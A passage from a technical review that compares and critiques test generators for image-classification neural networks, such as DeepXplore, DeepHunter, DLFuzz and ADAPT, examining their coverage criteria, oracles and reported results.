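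The paper's other coverage figures use different rules. The comparison with code coverage uses t = 0.75. In another experiment, DeepXplore reached 100% coverage of the LeNets in about seven seconds from nine seeds. That figure excludes the fully connected layers, in which every neuron takes input from the whole previous layer. Pei and colleagues left these layers out because some of their neurons were very hard to activate. In the usual LeNet-5 design, the two hidden layers of this kind contain 204 of the network's 268 neurons, so the 100% applies to only a small part of the network.

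The PDF detectors show that even full coverage can leave failures undiscovered. The ordinary test files alone activated 100% of the detectors' neurons, yet DeepXplore found between 789 and 1,253 differences in each detector. Foretellix's *DeepXplore and new ideas for verifying ML systems* (2017), a blog post from a company that works on verifying self-driving cars, explains why this should be expected. If developers never trained a driving network on left-hand traffic, the network may have no neurons for it, so a test set can activate every neuron without including any left-hand roads. DeepXplore's developers replied that they completely agreed.

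DeepXplore's main evidence for neuron coverage comes from pairs of MNIST digits. Each digit activated about 84 of LeNet-5's neurons. Two images of the same digit shared 74.2 active neurons on average, and two images of different digits shared 45.9, so the set of active neurons reflects the digit in the image. The experiment doesn't test whether activating new neurons leads to new errors, which Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) and others studied later.

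Researchers still report neuron coverage. *Testing Neural Networks via Bayesian-Guided Exploration of Decision Landscapes* (2026) includes a threshold-based version among its metrics, along with a score for how closely the generated images resemble the original data.

### Retraining on the generated images

Pei and colleagues also used the generated images as training data. They labelled 100 of them by majority vote, added them to the 60,000 MNIST training images, and trained the three LeNets for five more epochs (passes through the training data). This improved accuracy by 1 to 3% more than adding the same number of random or FGSM-style images.

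This is hard to reconcile with the accuracies DeepXplore reports elsewhere. The LeNets started between 98.3% and 99.0% on the ordinary test digits, so none could gain more than 1.7 percentage points. On that test set, a 3-point advantage would be possible only if the other methods had made the networks worse. This experiment may have used different starting networks or test images.

Gao and Han tried the same idea on German traffic signs, with much larger gains. They covered parts of the signs with black dots or rectangles and raised LeNet-1's accuracy on the altered images from 23.8% to 85.5%, which they report as an increase of 259.2%. But those altered images were part of the new training set, so the figure mainly shows that the network learned them. Gao and Han also used the original labels instead of the majority vote, because they had noticed that the vote "was not always correct".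 They kept seeds on which the networks disagreed from the start, which the original algorithm excludes.

DeepXplore can also use disagreement between networks to find mislabelled training data. Pei and colleagues trained one LeNet-5 on clean MNIST data and another on a copy in which 30% of the 9s were labelled as 1s. They used DeepXplore to generate images that the clean network classified as 9 and the other as 1, then searched the training set for the most similar images. This identified 95.6% of the mislabelled digits. The method needs a network trained on clean data, which someone with a corrupted dataset may not have.

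### Errors that all the networks share

Differential testing can't detect a mistake that every network makes. Pei and colleagues did not consider this a significant problem in practice, because developers build and train most networks independently, so they are unlikely to all make the same mistake.

Later research on image classifiers casts doubt on that. *Beyond Accuracy* (the 2020 paper on error consistency, not the 2025 comparison of classifiers with the same short title) found that sixteen convolutional networks trained on ImageNet made mistakes on the same images more consistently than different people did. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) found that training data matter more than architecture. ResNet-50 and VGG-16, both trained on ImageNet, had more errors in common than two copies of ResNet-50 trained on different datasets. The suggested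 explanation is that any sufficiently flexible network picks up the same shortcuts from the same data.

DeepXplore's ImageNet experiment compared VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet-50, which differed in architecture but not in training data. The two error-consistency papers did not use DeepXplore's images, so they can't show how many errors it missed. But they suggest that a tester who wants to catch shared mistakes should include networks trained on different data.

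Foretellix raised a related objection in 2017, that images that fool one network often fool others too. DeepXplore's developers answered that some errors carry over between networks but many do not, and that differential testing aims to find the latter. That is a fair description of the method, but it also means DeepXplore's count leaves out the errors that switching to another network would not fix.

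Some disagreements are not errors. Foretellix gives the example of a car that could safely turn either left or right. Two driving networks may also differ slightly on when it is safe to start a turn. Someone then has to check the disagreements by hand to find the real faults, although the method was meant to avoid this manual work.

Researchers still use disagreement as an oracle. *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) uses it to compare a new tool, LATTE, with two older ones. The paper reports both the number of disagreements and how they spread over pairs of predicted classes, such as 4 and 9. For SINVAD, one of the older tools, a few pairs dominated. Reporting the spread addresses part of Pei and colleagues' warning, since a thousand disagreements over the same two digits may have a single cause.

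DeepXplore is also harder to use as a baseline because it needs several networks, while many other generators test one at a time. DLFuzz, for example, compares a network's prediction on the altered image with its prediction on the seed. When a paper reports how many errors DeepXplore found in LeNet-5, readers also need to know which other networks were used, because a different set could have produced a different number.

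## DeepHunter, which mutates images under coverage feedback

DeepHunter uses coverage-guided fuzzing, which software testers developed for ordinary programs. It records which neurons respond to each altered image, so it needs access to the network's internal outputs, but it doesn't need gradients or a second network.

### Coverage-guided fuzzing

Fuzzing means running a program on many random or damaged inputs to see whether it crashes. Barton Miller coined the term in 1990, after he worked over a dial-up line during a thunderstorm and noticed that random errors in the data crashed common Unix utilities.

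Random inputs rarely get far into a program. Suppose a parser checks the first three bytes of a file in order and stops unless they spell "PDF". A random file passes all three checks about once in 16.8 million tries (256³). A coverage-guided fuzzer records which parts of the code each input runs and keeps any input that reaches a new part. Once a mutation produces the "P", the parser moves on to the second check, so the fuzzer keeps that file and mutates it further. If each mutation sets one of the three bytes to a random value, getting the next byte right takes 768 tries on average, and getting all three right takes about 2,300.

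*Coverage-guided Fuzzing for Feedforward Neural Networks* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2019), a short paper about DeepHunter, explains why ordinary fuzzers don't suit neural networks. Fuzzers such as American Fuzzy Lop flip bits, replace blocks of data and combine parts of different files, which often makes an image unrecognisable. Also, when a network makes a mistake, it outputs the wrong class instead of crashing. DeepHunter therefore uses image transformations instead of bit flips, counts a changed prediction as a failure, and measures coverage of neurons instead of code.

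The last substitution is the hardest to justify, because activating another neuron doesn't necessarily bring an input closer to being misclassified. In the parser, by contrast, an input has to pass the first check to reach the second, so new coverage is progress towards any bug further on.

### The fuzzing loop

DeepHunter first records each neuron's output range on the training data, which most of the DeepGauge criteria require. It then repeats the following steps:

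1. It selects a batch of images from a pool, which at first contains only the seeds.
2. It decides how many mutations each image in the batch gets.
3. It applies a randomly chosen transformation to the image.
4. It checks that the result is close enough to the seed for the seed's label to carry over. If not, it tries another transformation.
5. It runs the network on the mutated images.
6. If the network's prediction for a mutated image differs from its prediction for the seed, it saves the image as a failure.
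7. It adds the other mutated images to the pool if they raise coverage and discards them if they don't.

DeepHunter keeps altered images in the pool and can alter them again, so a failure may come after a long chain of changes. The network classifies every earlier image in the chain correctly, because DeepHunter never adds failures to the pool. One seed can also produce many failures.

Xie and colleagues suggest rerunning the passing images after each update to a model, to catch errors the update introduced. Developers can also use these images to compare a network with its quantized version, which stores numbers less precisely so that it can run on a phone.

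### Eight transformations and a limit on affine changes

DeepHunter has eight built-in transformations for images, in two groups:

- **Pixel-value transformations** change the contrast or brightness, blur the image, or add noise.
- **Affine transformations** shift, scale, shear or rotate the image. They move the picture's content around and keep straight lines straight.

A chain may include any number of pixel-value transformations but only one affine transformation. Xie and colleagues set this limit because, in their experience, repeated affine transformations tend to produce invalid images. For example, a 6 is still readable after one 15-degree rotation, but after twelve in the same direction it looks like a 9. Repeated shifts could push the digit out of the picture.

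Pixel-value changes can build up as well, but DeepHunter has a separate rule that limits their combined effect.

### The limit on changed pixels

The rule uses two measures of distance. $L_0$ is the number of pixels that differ between two images, and $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel. On the 0-to-255 scale, a mutated image $s'$ passes if

$$\begin{cases} L_\infty(s, s') \le 255 & \text{when } L_0(s, s') < \alpha \cdot size(s) \\ L_\infty(s, s') < \beta \cdot 255 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

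where $s$ is the seed and $size(s)$ is its number of pixels. The tester chooses α and β. The first line lets a small number of pixels take any value, and the second lets any number of pixels change by a limited amount.

For example, if α = 0.02 and β = 0.2, the threshold for a 784-pixel MNIST image is 0.02 × 784 = 15.68 changed pixels. A mutated image with fewer than 16 changed pixels therefore passes, whatever their new values are. If 16 or more pixels change, each change must be less than 0.2 × 255 = 51.

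An affine transformation would usually break this rule, because moving a white stroke by one pixel changes many pixels by up to 255. DeepHunter therefore applies the same transformation to the seed and measures the pixel changes from the transformed seed.

The limit of 51 equals 0.2 on the 0-to-1 scale, which is below the ε of 0.3 that Wang and colleagues used for FGSM on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, the same β would allow changes more than six times as large as an ε of 8/255. DeepHunter and FGSM may therefore search very different sets of images even before any rotation or shift, and which tool can make larger pixel changes depends on the dataset.

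The rule is easy to get wrong in code. MindSpore's *mindarmour.fuzz_testing.fuzzing 源代码*, the source code of a fuzzer for Huawei's machine-learning framework, credits DeepHunter and uses the same two values, 0.02 and 0.2. A comment in the code describes the rule correctly, but the code itself applies the two limits the wrong way round:

| Change to an MNIST digit | Pixels changed | Largest change | DeepHunter's rule | MindSpore's code |
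|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten white dots on the black background | 10 | 255 | allowed | not allowed |
| Twenty white dots on the black background | 20 | 255 | not allowed | allowed |
| Background brighter by 40 | most of 784 | 40 | allowed | allowed |
| Background brighter by 60 | most of 784 | 60 | not allowed | allowed |

MindSpore's code also compares each new image with the one it came from, which may itself be a mutated image, so small changes can add up without limit. In the accompanying example, pixel values run from 0 to 1, so no change comes near 51 and the check would reject nothing.

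Even a correct implementation can't guarantee that the original label still fits the mutated image. *CAGFuzz* (2019), which introduces another test generator, calls limits of this kind shallow because they are based on pixel changes rather than on what the image shows. Fifteen white pixels are enough to add a short bar to the top of a 1 and make it look like a 7. The rule would allow this change, though random noise is unlikely to produce it.

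*Examples of DeepHunter Fuzz Testing Results*, a web page of sample images published by DeepHunter's developers, shows a harder case, a handwritten 3 that the network misclassifies after a chain of 14 steps. By then, dots surround the digit and form a shape that the developers compare to a dotted rectangle or a zero. They present this as a failure that random changes without coverage feedback would have trouble producing. That may be true, but one example can't establish it. The example also raises a doubt about the oracle, because if people can see a zero around the 3, the right label is less certain than it was for the seed.

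### How DeepHunter picks the next image

DeepHunter picks images from the pool at random, but it favours those it has mutated less often. In the notation of *FuzzInsight* (2026), a study of how fuzzers for neural networks select seeds, $g(s)$ is the number of times the tool has mutated image $s$. The selection probability is

$$P(s) = \begin{cases} 1 - \dfrac{g(s)}{\gamma} & \text{if } g(s) < (1 - p_{min})\,\gamma \\ p_{min} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

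The tester sets γ, which controls how fast the probability falls, and $p_{min}$, the lowest value it can reach. With γ = 10 and $p_{min}$ = 0.2, for example, P is 1 for a new image, 0.6 after four rounds of mutation, and 0.2 from the eighth round on. The values for the images in the pool don't add up to 1, so they work as weights. A new image is five times as likely to be picked as one at the minimum.

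Many ordinary fuzzers instead favour the newest inputs, because small changes to an input that has just reached a new part of a program may well reach neighbouring parts. TensorFuzz, another fuzzer for neural networks, follows this approach. According to *FuzzInsight*, it draws the next image from a small, changing reservoir that holds six images by default. This lets it build long chains quickly, but it may neglect many of the original seeds.

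Guo and colleagues describe later tools that combine the two ideas. CriticalFuzz weighs an image's potential to raise coverage against how often the fuzzer has already selected it, and DeepController also considers when the image entered the pool.

### The 2018 preprint

DeepHunter first appeared in a preprint, *Coverage-Guided Fuzzing for Deep Neural Networks* (2018). Its experiments cover seven networks and six coverage criteria, with 24 hours for each run. The results for LeNet-1 show how much the choice of criterion matters:

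| Criterion used as feedback | Coverage reached on that criterion | Error-revealing images |
|---|---|---|
| k-multisection coverage | 92.2% | about 1,100 |
| Neuron coverage | 31.3% | about 6,900 |

The two percentages measure different things, so we can't use them to tell which run exercised the network more thoroughly. The run guided by k-multisection coverage reached the higher percentage, but the run guided by neuron coverage found six times as many errors.

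The way DeepHunter fills its pool may explain the difference. LeNet-1 has 52 neurons, so plain neuron coverage can rise at most 52 times. With 1,000 sections per neuron, k-multisection coverage has 52,000 sections to fill, and even a slight change in brightness may reach a new one. The pool may therefore fill with images that barely differ from their seeds. DeepHunter keeps far fewer images under neuron coverage, and they have changed the network's behaviour more. Some of them may already be close to a misclassification. Further mutations would then produce many failures from the same few images, and the preprint's error count would overstate how many different weaknesses DeepHunter found.

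DeepHunter found no errors on ResNet-20 when it was guided by neuron coverage, a coarse criterion, probably because mutated images hardly ever raised neuron coverage on this network. If no mutated images enter the pool, DeepHunter keeps making single changes to the original seeds and never builds the longer chains of mutations that lead to failures.

The zero is therefore not good evidence that ResNet-20 is robust. Ghamizi and colleagues used a different CIFAR-10 network and different limits on the changes, but the 57.5% accuracy they measured on common corruptions makes it hard to believe that ResNet-20 has no failures of this kind.

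The preprint's four research questions are whether DeepHunter raises coverage, whether its images help to evaluate a model, whether it finds errors under different criteria, and whether it detects defects that quantization introduces. None is about how DeepHunter compares with another tool, so a paper can cite the preprint to explain how DeepHunter works, but not to show that DeepHunter was better than its competitors.

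### The peer-reviewed version

Xie and colleagues published the comparison in July 2019, in *DeepHunter: A Coverage-Guided Fuzz Testing Framework for Deep Neural Networks*, at ISSTA, a conference on software testing. This version has a new title and different experiments, which use five coverage criteria instead of six and compare four ways of selecting seeds. They report that selecting for diversity generally matters more than selecting recent images, for coverage and for finding defects. They also report that DeepHunter outperformed existing tools in coverage and in the number and diversity of defects.

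In the conference programme's abstract, Xie and colleagues wrote that DeepHunter "significantly" outperformed its competitors, which they named as TensorFuzz and DeepTest. They also wrote that it caught four times as many quantization defects as TensorFuzz on MobileNet, a network designed for phones. The published abstract leaves out "significantly" and the fourfold figure.

In the ISSTA paper, Xie and colleagues also report a validity ratio, which is the share of mutated images that still mean the same as their seeds. They give it as "up to" 98%, which makes 98% the best result instead of a typical one. The conference programme had listed the figure as 98%, without "up to".

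Even a validity ratio of 98% could leave the error count in doubt. Suppose a tool generates 10,000 images, of which 200 are invalid, and the network misclassifies 400. If all the invalid images are among those 400, half of the reported errors are not real. A validity ratio for the misclassified images alone would be more useful, because invalid images are more likely than valid ones to change the prediction.

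### Seed selection in numbers

The short 2019 paper, presented at the ASE conference on software engineering, gives detailed figures for seed selection. Xie and colleagues ran DeepHunter on LeNet-4 for 2,000 iterations with 500 correctly classified seeds. They used neuron coverage as feedback and changed only the selection rule. A further run used no coverage feedback at all:

| Selection rule | Errors on LeNet-4 |
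|---|---|
| DeepHunter's rule, which favours less-used images | 2,096 |
| Uniform random choice from the pool | 2,030 |
| TensorFuzz's rule, which favours recent images | 680 |
| DeepTest's rule, which favours recent images | 677 |
| Random testing without coverage feedback | 390 |

DeepHunter's rule found three times as many errors as either rule that favours recent images, but only 3% more than a uniform random choice, which needs no formula or settings. Xie and colleagues give one count per rule and no measure of variation between runs, so the 3% could be chance. The table is good evidence against favouring recent images in this setting, but weak evidence for the probability formula.

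For the rows labelled TensorFuzz and DeepTest in the paper's charts, Xie and colleagues ran those tools' seed selection rules inside DeepHunter, with its transformations and coverage feedback. This is a sensible way to isolate the effect of seed selection, but it doesn't show how the complete tools would have performed. TensorFuzz, for instance, has its own way of measuring coverage.

The gap between 2,030 and 390 may overstate the effect of coverage feedback. DeepHunter uses the feedback to choose which images to keep and alter again, so changes can build up in an image. The paper doesn't say whether the random run also altered images repeatedly. If it altered only the original seeds, some of the gap comes from DeepHunter's repeated changes, and keeping images at random might have had the same effect. A run that kept as many images as DeepHunter, but chose them without using coverage, would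 settle the question.

The ranking also depends on what the study measures. With k-multisection coverage as feedback, random testing reached higher coverage than both rules that favour recent images. Xie and colleagues call this result surprising.

In the same paper, they compared the criteria with DeepHunter's own selection rule. On LeNet-4, neuron coverage led to the most errors (2,096), followed by top-k neuron coverage (2,032), strong neuron activation coverage (1,858), neuron boundary coverage (1,743) and k-multisection coverage (1,124). Neuron coverage also led to more errors than k-multisection coverage on LeNet-1 in the preprint, but the difference there was a factor of six, compared with less than two on LeNet-4.

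### Which DeepHunter a paper means

A paper that lists "DeepHunter" as a baseline could be referring to any of three publications:

| | Preprint, 2018 | ISSTA, 2019 | ASE, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage criteria | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Comparison of seed selection rules | no | yes, 4 rules | yes, 4 rules |
| Comparison with other tools | none | TensorFuzz and DeepTest | only their selection rules |

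The citation is sometimes a clue to which version of DeepHunter an experiment used. *DeepSmartFuzzer*, by Demir, Eniser and Sen, cites the preprint, "Xie et al., 2018". But readers can't tell from a citation alone which code the experimenters ran or how they configured it, and the settings can change the result greatly.

An error count for DeepHunter means little without the network and the running time. In the ASE experiment, an iteration took about 0.24 seconds, so 2,000 iterations took about eight minutes and found 2,096 errors on LeNet-4, or about 260 a minute. In the preprint, DeepHunter found about 6,900 errors on LeNet-1 in 24 hours, or fewer than five a minute. Both runs used neuron coverage as feedback, but the networks and the number of seeds differ, and a long run may find most of its errors early, so the two rates don't show that one version is faster.

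Papers also need to report the criterion, since the same tool found thousands of errors on LeNet-1 and none on ResNet-20 with neuron coverage as feedback. They also need to give the criterion's activation threshold, if it has one. The number of seeds matters because starting with more can increase the number of errors found, as *Time cost of seed selection* notes. Readers also need the selection rule, the limits α and β, and the allowed range of each transformation, because a tester who permits larger rotations will usually find more failures. These choices can be combined in many ways, and *FuzzInsight* compares 84 fuzzing configurations.

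Anyone who uses a reimplementation should name it. MindSpore's fuzzer, for example, differs from DeepHunter in more than its pixel limits. It picks seeds at random without DeepHunter's probability formula, and it returns any image that raises coverage to the pool, even if the network already misclassifies it, so one failure can lead to many more. Its documentation includes an example with 90-degree rotations, which would turn a digit on its side.

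MindSpore's fuzzer can use FGSM and PGD as mutations alongside rotation and blur. If an experimenter enabled FGSM in the fuzzer and labelled the results "DeepHunter", a table comparing DeepHunter with FGSM would compare FGSM with a tool that includes it.

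## What the other common tools mutate or optimise

DLFuzz, ADAPT, TensorFuzz and several other tools often appear in the same results tables as FGSM, DeepXplore and DeepHunter. They differ most in what they change. Some search for small pixel changes, others rotate or blur the whole image, and newer ones alter the latent code from which a generative model produces an image. DistXplore works on a whole set of images at a time. Gradient-based tools need access to the model's weights, and most coverage-guided tools need the outputs of its hidden neurons.

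### DLFuzz

DLFuzz adapts DeepXplore's approach to a single network. Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *DLFuzz*, wanted to spare testers the search for several networks that do the same job. Their tool compares a network's prediction for an altered image with the same network's prediction for the seed, and counts a changed prediction as an error. Like DeepXplore, it needs no labels. It follows the gradient of

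$$obj = \sum_{i=1}^{k} c_i - c + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{m} n_i$$

where $c$ is the score of the class that the network gave the seed, $c_i$ are the scores of the $k$ next-highest classes, $n_i$ are the outputs of $m$ chosen hidden neurons, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the neurons. The default values are k = 4 and m = 10.

Suppose the network scores a handwritten 4 at 0.70 for "4", 0.15 for "9", and 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02 for the next three digits. If we ignore the neurons, the objective is (0.15 + 0.05 + 0.03 + 0.02) − 0.70 = −0.45. If one step moves the "4" to 0.45 and the "9" to 0.40 and leaves the other three scores unchanged, the objective rises to 0.05. The network still predicts a 4, so the search continues.

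DLFuzz applies each gradient three times and runs the network after each change. If the prediction changes, it saves the image as a failure. It also continues the search from images that raise neuron coverage and stay close to the seed, so one seed can produce several failures.

It can choose neurons that past images activated often, neurons they activated rarely, neurons with large weights, or neurons whose output is near the activation threshold. By default, it picks the most often activated neurons, a rule that did slightly better than the others in the paper's tests. This is an odd way to raise coverage, since coverage rises only when a new neuron activates.

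Guo, Jiang and colleagues tested DLFuzz on DeepXplore's six MNIST and ImageNet networks, with 20 random images for each:

| Measure | DLFuzz compared with DeepXplore | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Failures ("adversarial inputs") | 135% to 584.62% more | 338.59% more |
| Neuron coverage | 1.10% to 5.59% higher | 2.86% higher |
| Distance from the seed | 79.56% to 96.77% smaller | 89.82% smaller |
| Time per failure | 59.42% longer on ResNet-50, shorter on the others | 20.11% shorter |

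The failure counts depend heavily on how many failures each tool is allowed to find per seed. DeepXplore moves to the next seed after one disagreement. On MNIST it found 20 failures from 20 seeds, the most it can find in one pass. The 135% increase comes from a LeNet on which DLFuzz found 47 failures, or 2.35 per seed. DeepXplore had already succeeded on every seed there, so DLFuzz can't have succeeded on more. The 584.62% increase comes from an ImageNet network on which DLFuzz found 89 failures and DeepXplore found 13. DLFuzz may have succeeded on more seeds, but the total doesn't show how many.

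The coverage gain is small by comparison. If the figures are percentage points, the 5.59-point gain on LeNet-1 would be about three of its 52 neurons. A tool can therefore produce several times as many failures while activating almost the same neurons.

The smaller distances partly reflect different aims, since Pei and colleagues meant DeepXplore's changes to be visible. DLFuzz's distance limit of 0.02 applies to the images it keeps for further mutation, not to the failures it counts. The failures' average distance was about 0.27 on one LeNet and 0.28 on another. Guo, Jiang and colleagues checked all 366 of DLFuzz's failures by eye and found none in which the object had changed.

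### A changed label and a disagreement

DLFuzz and DeepXplore also count different events. Suppose three networks classify pictures of a handwritten 4, and DLFuzz is testing network 1:

| What happens | DLFuzz on network 1 | DeepXplore on all three |
|---|---|---|
| All three read the seed as 4 and the altered image as 9 | error | no error |
| Only network 1 changes from 4 to 9 | error | error |
| Only network 2 changes from 4 to 9 | no error | error |
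| Network 1 misreads the seed as 9 but reads the altered image correctly; the others always answer 4 | error | seed excluded |

A changed label shows that one network's prediction is unstable near a seed, while a disagreement shows that the networks classify the same image differently. DeepXplore's search is harder in one respect, because it must change the target network's prediction without changing the others'.

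In the last row of the table, DLFuzz saves an image that the network classifies correctly. Its rule guarantees only that one of the two predictions is wrong, and that may be the prediction for the seed. This should be rare on MNIST, where the LeNets make few mistakes. It matters more on ImageNet, where a VGG-19 with 71.3% accuracy, the figure in the ADAPT paper, would misclassify nearly six of 20 random seeds before DLFuzz changed them.

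The reported increase of 338.59% therefore comes from comparing counts of two different events. A fairer comparison would use labelled seeds and check every saved image on the same network.

### ADAPT

ADAPT comes closer to that comparison. It also learns how to choose neurons while it runs, whereas DLFuzz follows a fixed rule. *Effective White-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks with Adaptive Neuron-Selection Strategy* (Lee, Cha and colleagues, 2020) describes each neuron by 29 yes-or-no features, such as whether it lies in the last quarter of the network or whether any image has activated it. A strategy assigns a weight to each feature. ADAPT adds up the weights for each neuron and picks the ten with the highest totals.

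It starts by trying 100 random strategies and recording which neurons each covered. It then selects the strategies that covered the most, alone or together, mixes the weights of random pairs, adds a little noise and tries the new strategies. At each step it changes the image to raise the outputs of the chosen neurons. This objective does not push the image towards a wrong class, so the failures are a by-product of the search for coverage.

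Lee and colleagues ran DeepXplore and DLFuzz in the same framework, on one network at a time and with labelled seeds, so that the tools differed mainly in how they chose neurons. This isolates the effect of neuron choice, but it leaves out the disagreement between networks that defines the original DeepXplore. Each tool had ten minutes per seed on the LeNets and an hour per seed on VGG-19 and ResNet-50. The results for LeNet-4, with top-k neuron coverage as the guide, show how much the choice of measure matters:

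| Tool | Average failures per seed | Different pairs of seed and wrong label | Seeds with a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | 955.8 | 48 | 16 of 20 |
| Random choice of neurons | 178.8 | 33 | 14 of 20 |
| DLFuzz, three rules in turn | 41.1 | 20 | 12 of 20 |
| DeepXplore's choice of neurons | 11.1 | 15 | 7 of 20 |
| DLFuzz, most activated neurons | 1,079.7 | 1 | 1 of 20 |
| TensorFuzz | 0 | 0 | 0 of 20 |

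DLFuzz with its default rule found the most failures, roughly 21,600, but they all came from one seed and had the same wrong label. Lee and colleagues explain that the most activated neurons stay the same throughout a run, so the tool keeps making similar images. Choosing neurons at random produced more distinct wrong labels than DeepXplore's rule or either version of DLFuzz.

Lee and colleagues report that, across all their experiments, ADAPT was three times as effective as the other tools at raising coverage and about six times as effective at finding different wrong labels. It found a failure for 86% of the seeds, compared with 69% for the best of the older tools. On VGG-19 it reached 67.8% neuron coverage, compared with 49.5% for the next-best tool. The strategies it learned for the LeNets avoided the neurons that images activated most often, whereas DLFuzz targets those neurons by default.

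### Neurons linked to errors

Some tools select neurons for their connection with mistakes instead of their effect on coverage. *DeepFault* (2019) borrows formulas that software engineers use to locate faulty lines of code. One of them, Tarantula, gives a neuron $n$ the suspiciousness score

$$T(n) = \frac{a_f / F}{a_f / F + a_s / S}$$

where $F$ and $S$ are the numbers of images that the network gets wrong and right, and $a_f$ and $a_s$ are how many of each activate the neuron. A neuron that responds to 8 of 10 misclassified images and 20 of 100 correctly classified ones scores 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.8. DeepFault then follows gradients to make new images that raise the outputs of the most suspicious neurons.

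The score measures association, so if a network often misreads sevens with a crossbar, a neuron that detects crossbars will look suspicious even if the fault lies elsewhere. DeepFault's experiments compare Tarantula with two similar formulas, Ochiai and D*, and with a random choice of neurons. They were not designed to compare DeepFault with other test generators, so they can't support a claim that DeepFault beats DeepXplore or DLFuzz.

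DeepSensor, introduced by Jin, Chen and colleagues (2022) in *Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors*, tests a neuron's influence more directly. It adds small changes to images and estimates how much each neuron contributes to the resulting change in loss. The estimate uses the Shapley value, which averages the effect of switching the neuron off over different combinations of the other neurons. DeepSensor then searches for images that activate as many influential neurons as possible, using particle swarm optimisation, in which many candidate images move towards the best ones found so far. Jin and colleagues report that it found about 1.2 times as many errors from adversarial inputs as earlier tools did.

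### DeepTest and TensorFuzz

DeepTest transforms road images, for example by blurring them or adding fog, to test networks that predict steering angles. According to the survey by Guo and colleagues, it searches greedily for transformations that raise coverage, so it needs the outputs of hidden neurons. It doesn't use gradients or search pixel by pixel. Its oracle depends on the steering angle, which digit classifiers don't have, so a study that uses DeepTest as a baseline on MNIST has to replace the oracle and is therefore using a modified version of the tool.

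*TensorFuzz* (2018) mutates inputs at random. To measure coverage, it treats the activations that an input produces as a point in space and uses an approximate nearest-neighbour search to find the closest stored point. If the distance between the two points exceeds a threshold, the tool keeps the input.

For example, suppose the only stored point for two neurons is (0.9, 0.1) and the threshold is 0.5. TensorFuzz discards an input that produces (0.8, 0.2), which is about 0.14 away, but keeps one that produces (0.1, 0.9), which is about 1.13 away. This measure has no maximum and can't be expressed as a percentage. Ranking TensorFuzz by neuron coverage therefore measures something it does not optimise.

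The tester also chooses what counts as a failure. According to Ben Braiek and Khomh's summary of the tool's own experiments, TensorFuzz did better than random search at three tasks: finding inputs that made a calculation return NaN ("not a number"), finding inputs on which a 32-bit network and its 16-bit version gave different answers, and finding unwanted behaviour in a language model that writes one character at a time. A NaN is an error whatever the input shows, so that task needs no labels.

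Lee and colleagues gave TensorFuzz a very different task, finding misclassified images while keeping changes small. It ran about 1.7 times as fast as ADAPT but found no failures in any experiment. In the DeepHunter experiments, TensorFuzz's seed selection rule did find errors when it ran with DeepHunter's transformations. The networks and limits differed, but the results suggest that the kind of mutation matters a great deal.

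### Generative models

Random pixel changes nearly always make an image noisier. Another way to search is to use a generative model, which is trained to produce images from a short list of numbers called a latent code. A small change to the code can alter the slant of a digit or the thickness of its strokes.

SINVAD (Kang, Feldt and Yoo, 2020) uses a variational autoencoder, a model that compresses an image into a latent code and reconstructs the image from it. The tool changes the code, decodes it and gives the resulting image to the classifier. Because the autoencoder learned from real examples, most of its images resemble the training data. However, the tool is unlikely to find failures on kinds of images that the autoencoder can't generate.

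AdvGAN (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2018) is an attack that trains a generator network to produce a pattern of pixel changes for each image. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the altered images from real ones, and training rewards the generator when both the discriminator and the classifier under attack misclassify its images. The standard version needs the classifier's gradients during training, but the trained generator can then alter each new image in one pass without them. CAGFuzz also trains a generator, but combines it with neuron coverage.

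Later tools mostly search the latent code. CIT4DNN (2024) covers combinations of latent values systematically, and RBT4DNN (2025) derives tests from written requirements. Mimicry (2025) uses StyleGAN, a generator whose layers control different features, from overall shape to fine detail. Mimicry mixes the codes of two classes to find images near the classifier's decision boundary. It needs only the classifier's scores and a good generator for the task. LATTE (2026) belongs to the same family.

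### Truncation and the share of valid failures

Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, studied a setting called truncation in a Mimicry-style generator. Truncation pulls a latent code $w$ towards the average code $\bar{w}$:

$$w' = \bar{w} + \psi (w - \bar{w})$$

At ψ = 1 the code stays as it is. If one value in the code is 2.0 and its average is 0.5, then ψ = 0.6 changes the value to 1.4. Lower values of ψ usually give more realistic but less varied images.

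The study compares two ways of finding failures. Style mixing blends the code with that of a rival class and uses a binary search to find the smallest blend that changes the prediction, while limiting how much the image may change. First-flip search lowers ψ step by step until the prediction changes, without any blending. An adaptive version of style mixing lowers ψ separately for each starting code, so that some codes pass initial checks they would otherwise fail.

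Each start is a random latent code, not an existing image, so the expected label is the class that the generator was told to draw. Two people then judged whether each failure was a valid example of that class. The table shows how many of 25 failures passed, how many starts each method used, and the ratio of the two:

| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style mixing, no truncation | 11 from 504 (2.2%) | 23 from 431 (5.3%) | 13 from 275 (4.7%) |
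| Style mixing, ψ = 0.6 | 20 from 455 (4.4%) | 24 from 392 (6.1%) | 17 from 158 (10.7%) |
| Style mixing, ψ = 0.5 | 17 from 448 (3.8%) | 25 from 526 (4.8%) | 16 from 118 (13.5%) |
| Style mixing, adaptive ψ | 15 from 161 (9.3%) | 22 from 169 (13.0%) | 13 from 255 (5.1%) |
| First-flip search | 19 from 499 (3.8%) | 25 from 93 (26.8%) | 16 from 266 (6.0%) |

Moderate truncation raised the number of valid failures on MNIST from 11 to 20 out of 25. It also made the valid images more alike, with their average pairwise perceptual distance falling from 0.194 to 0.152. The adaptive version used far fewer starts on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST but had little advantage on CIFAR-10.

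The paper calls the percentages a fault detection rate, which it defines as the share of valid images that the classifier gets wrong. But the figures in its results table are valid failures divided by the number of starts, so they measure how productive the search was, not how often the classifier fails on valid images in general.

The paper's abstract favours style mixing, but its answer to the second research question calls first-flip search the most efficient. In the table, the best style-mixing setting wins on MNIST and CIFAR-10, while first-flip search wins by a wide margin on Fashion-MNIST. This comparison favours style mixing because it uses the best of seven settings, whereas first-flip search had only one. With only 25 failures per setting, the evidence doesn't support an overall winner.

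### DistXplore

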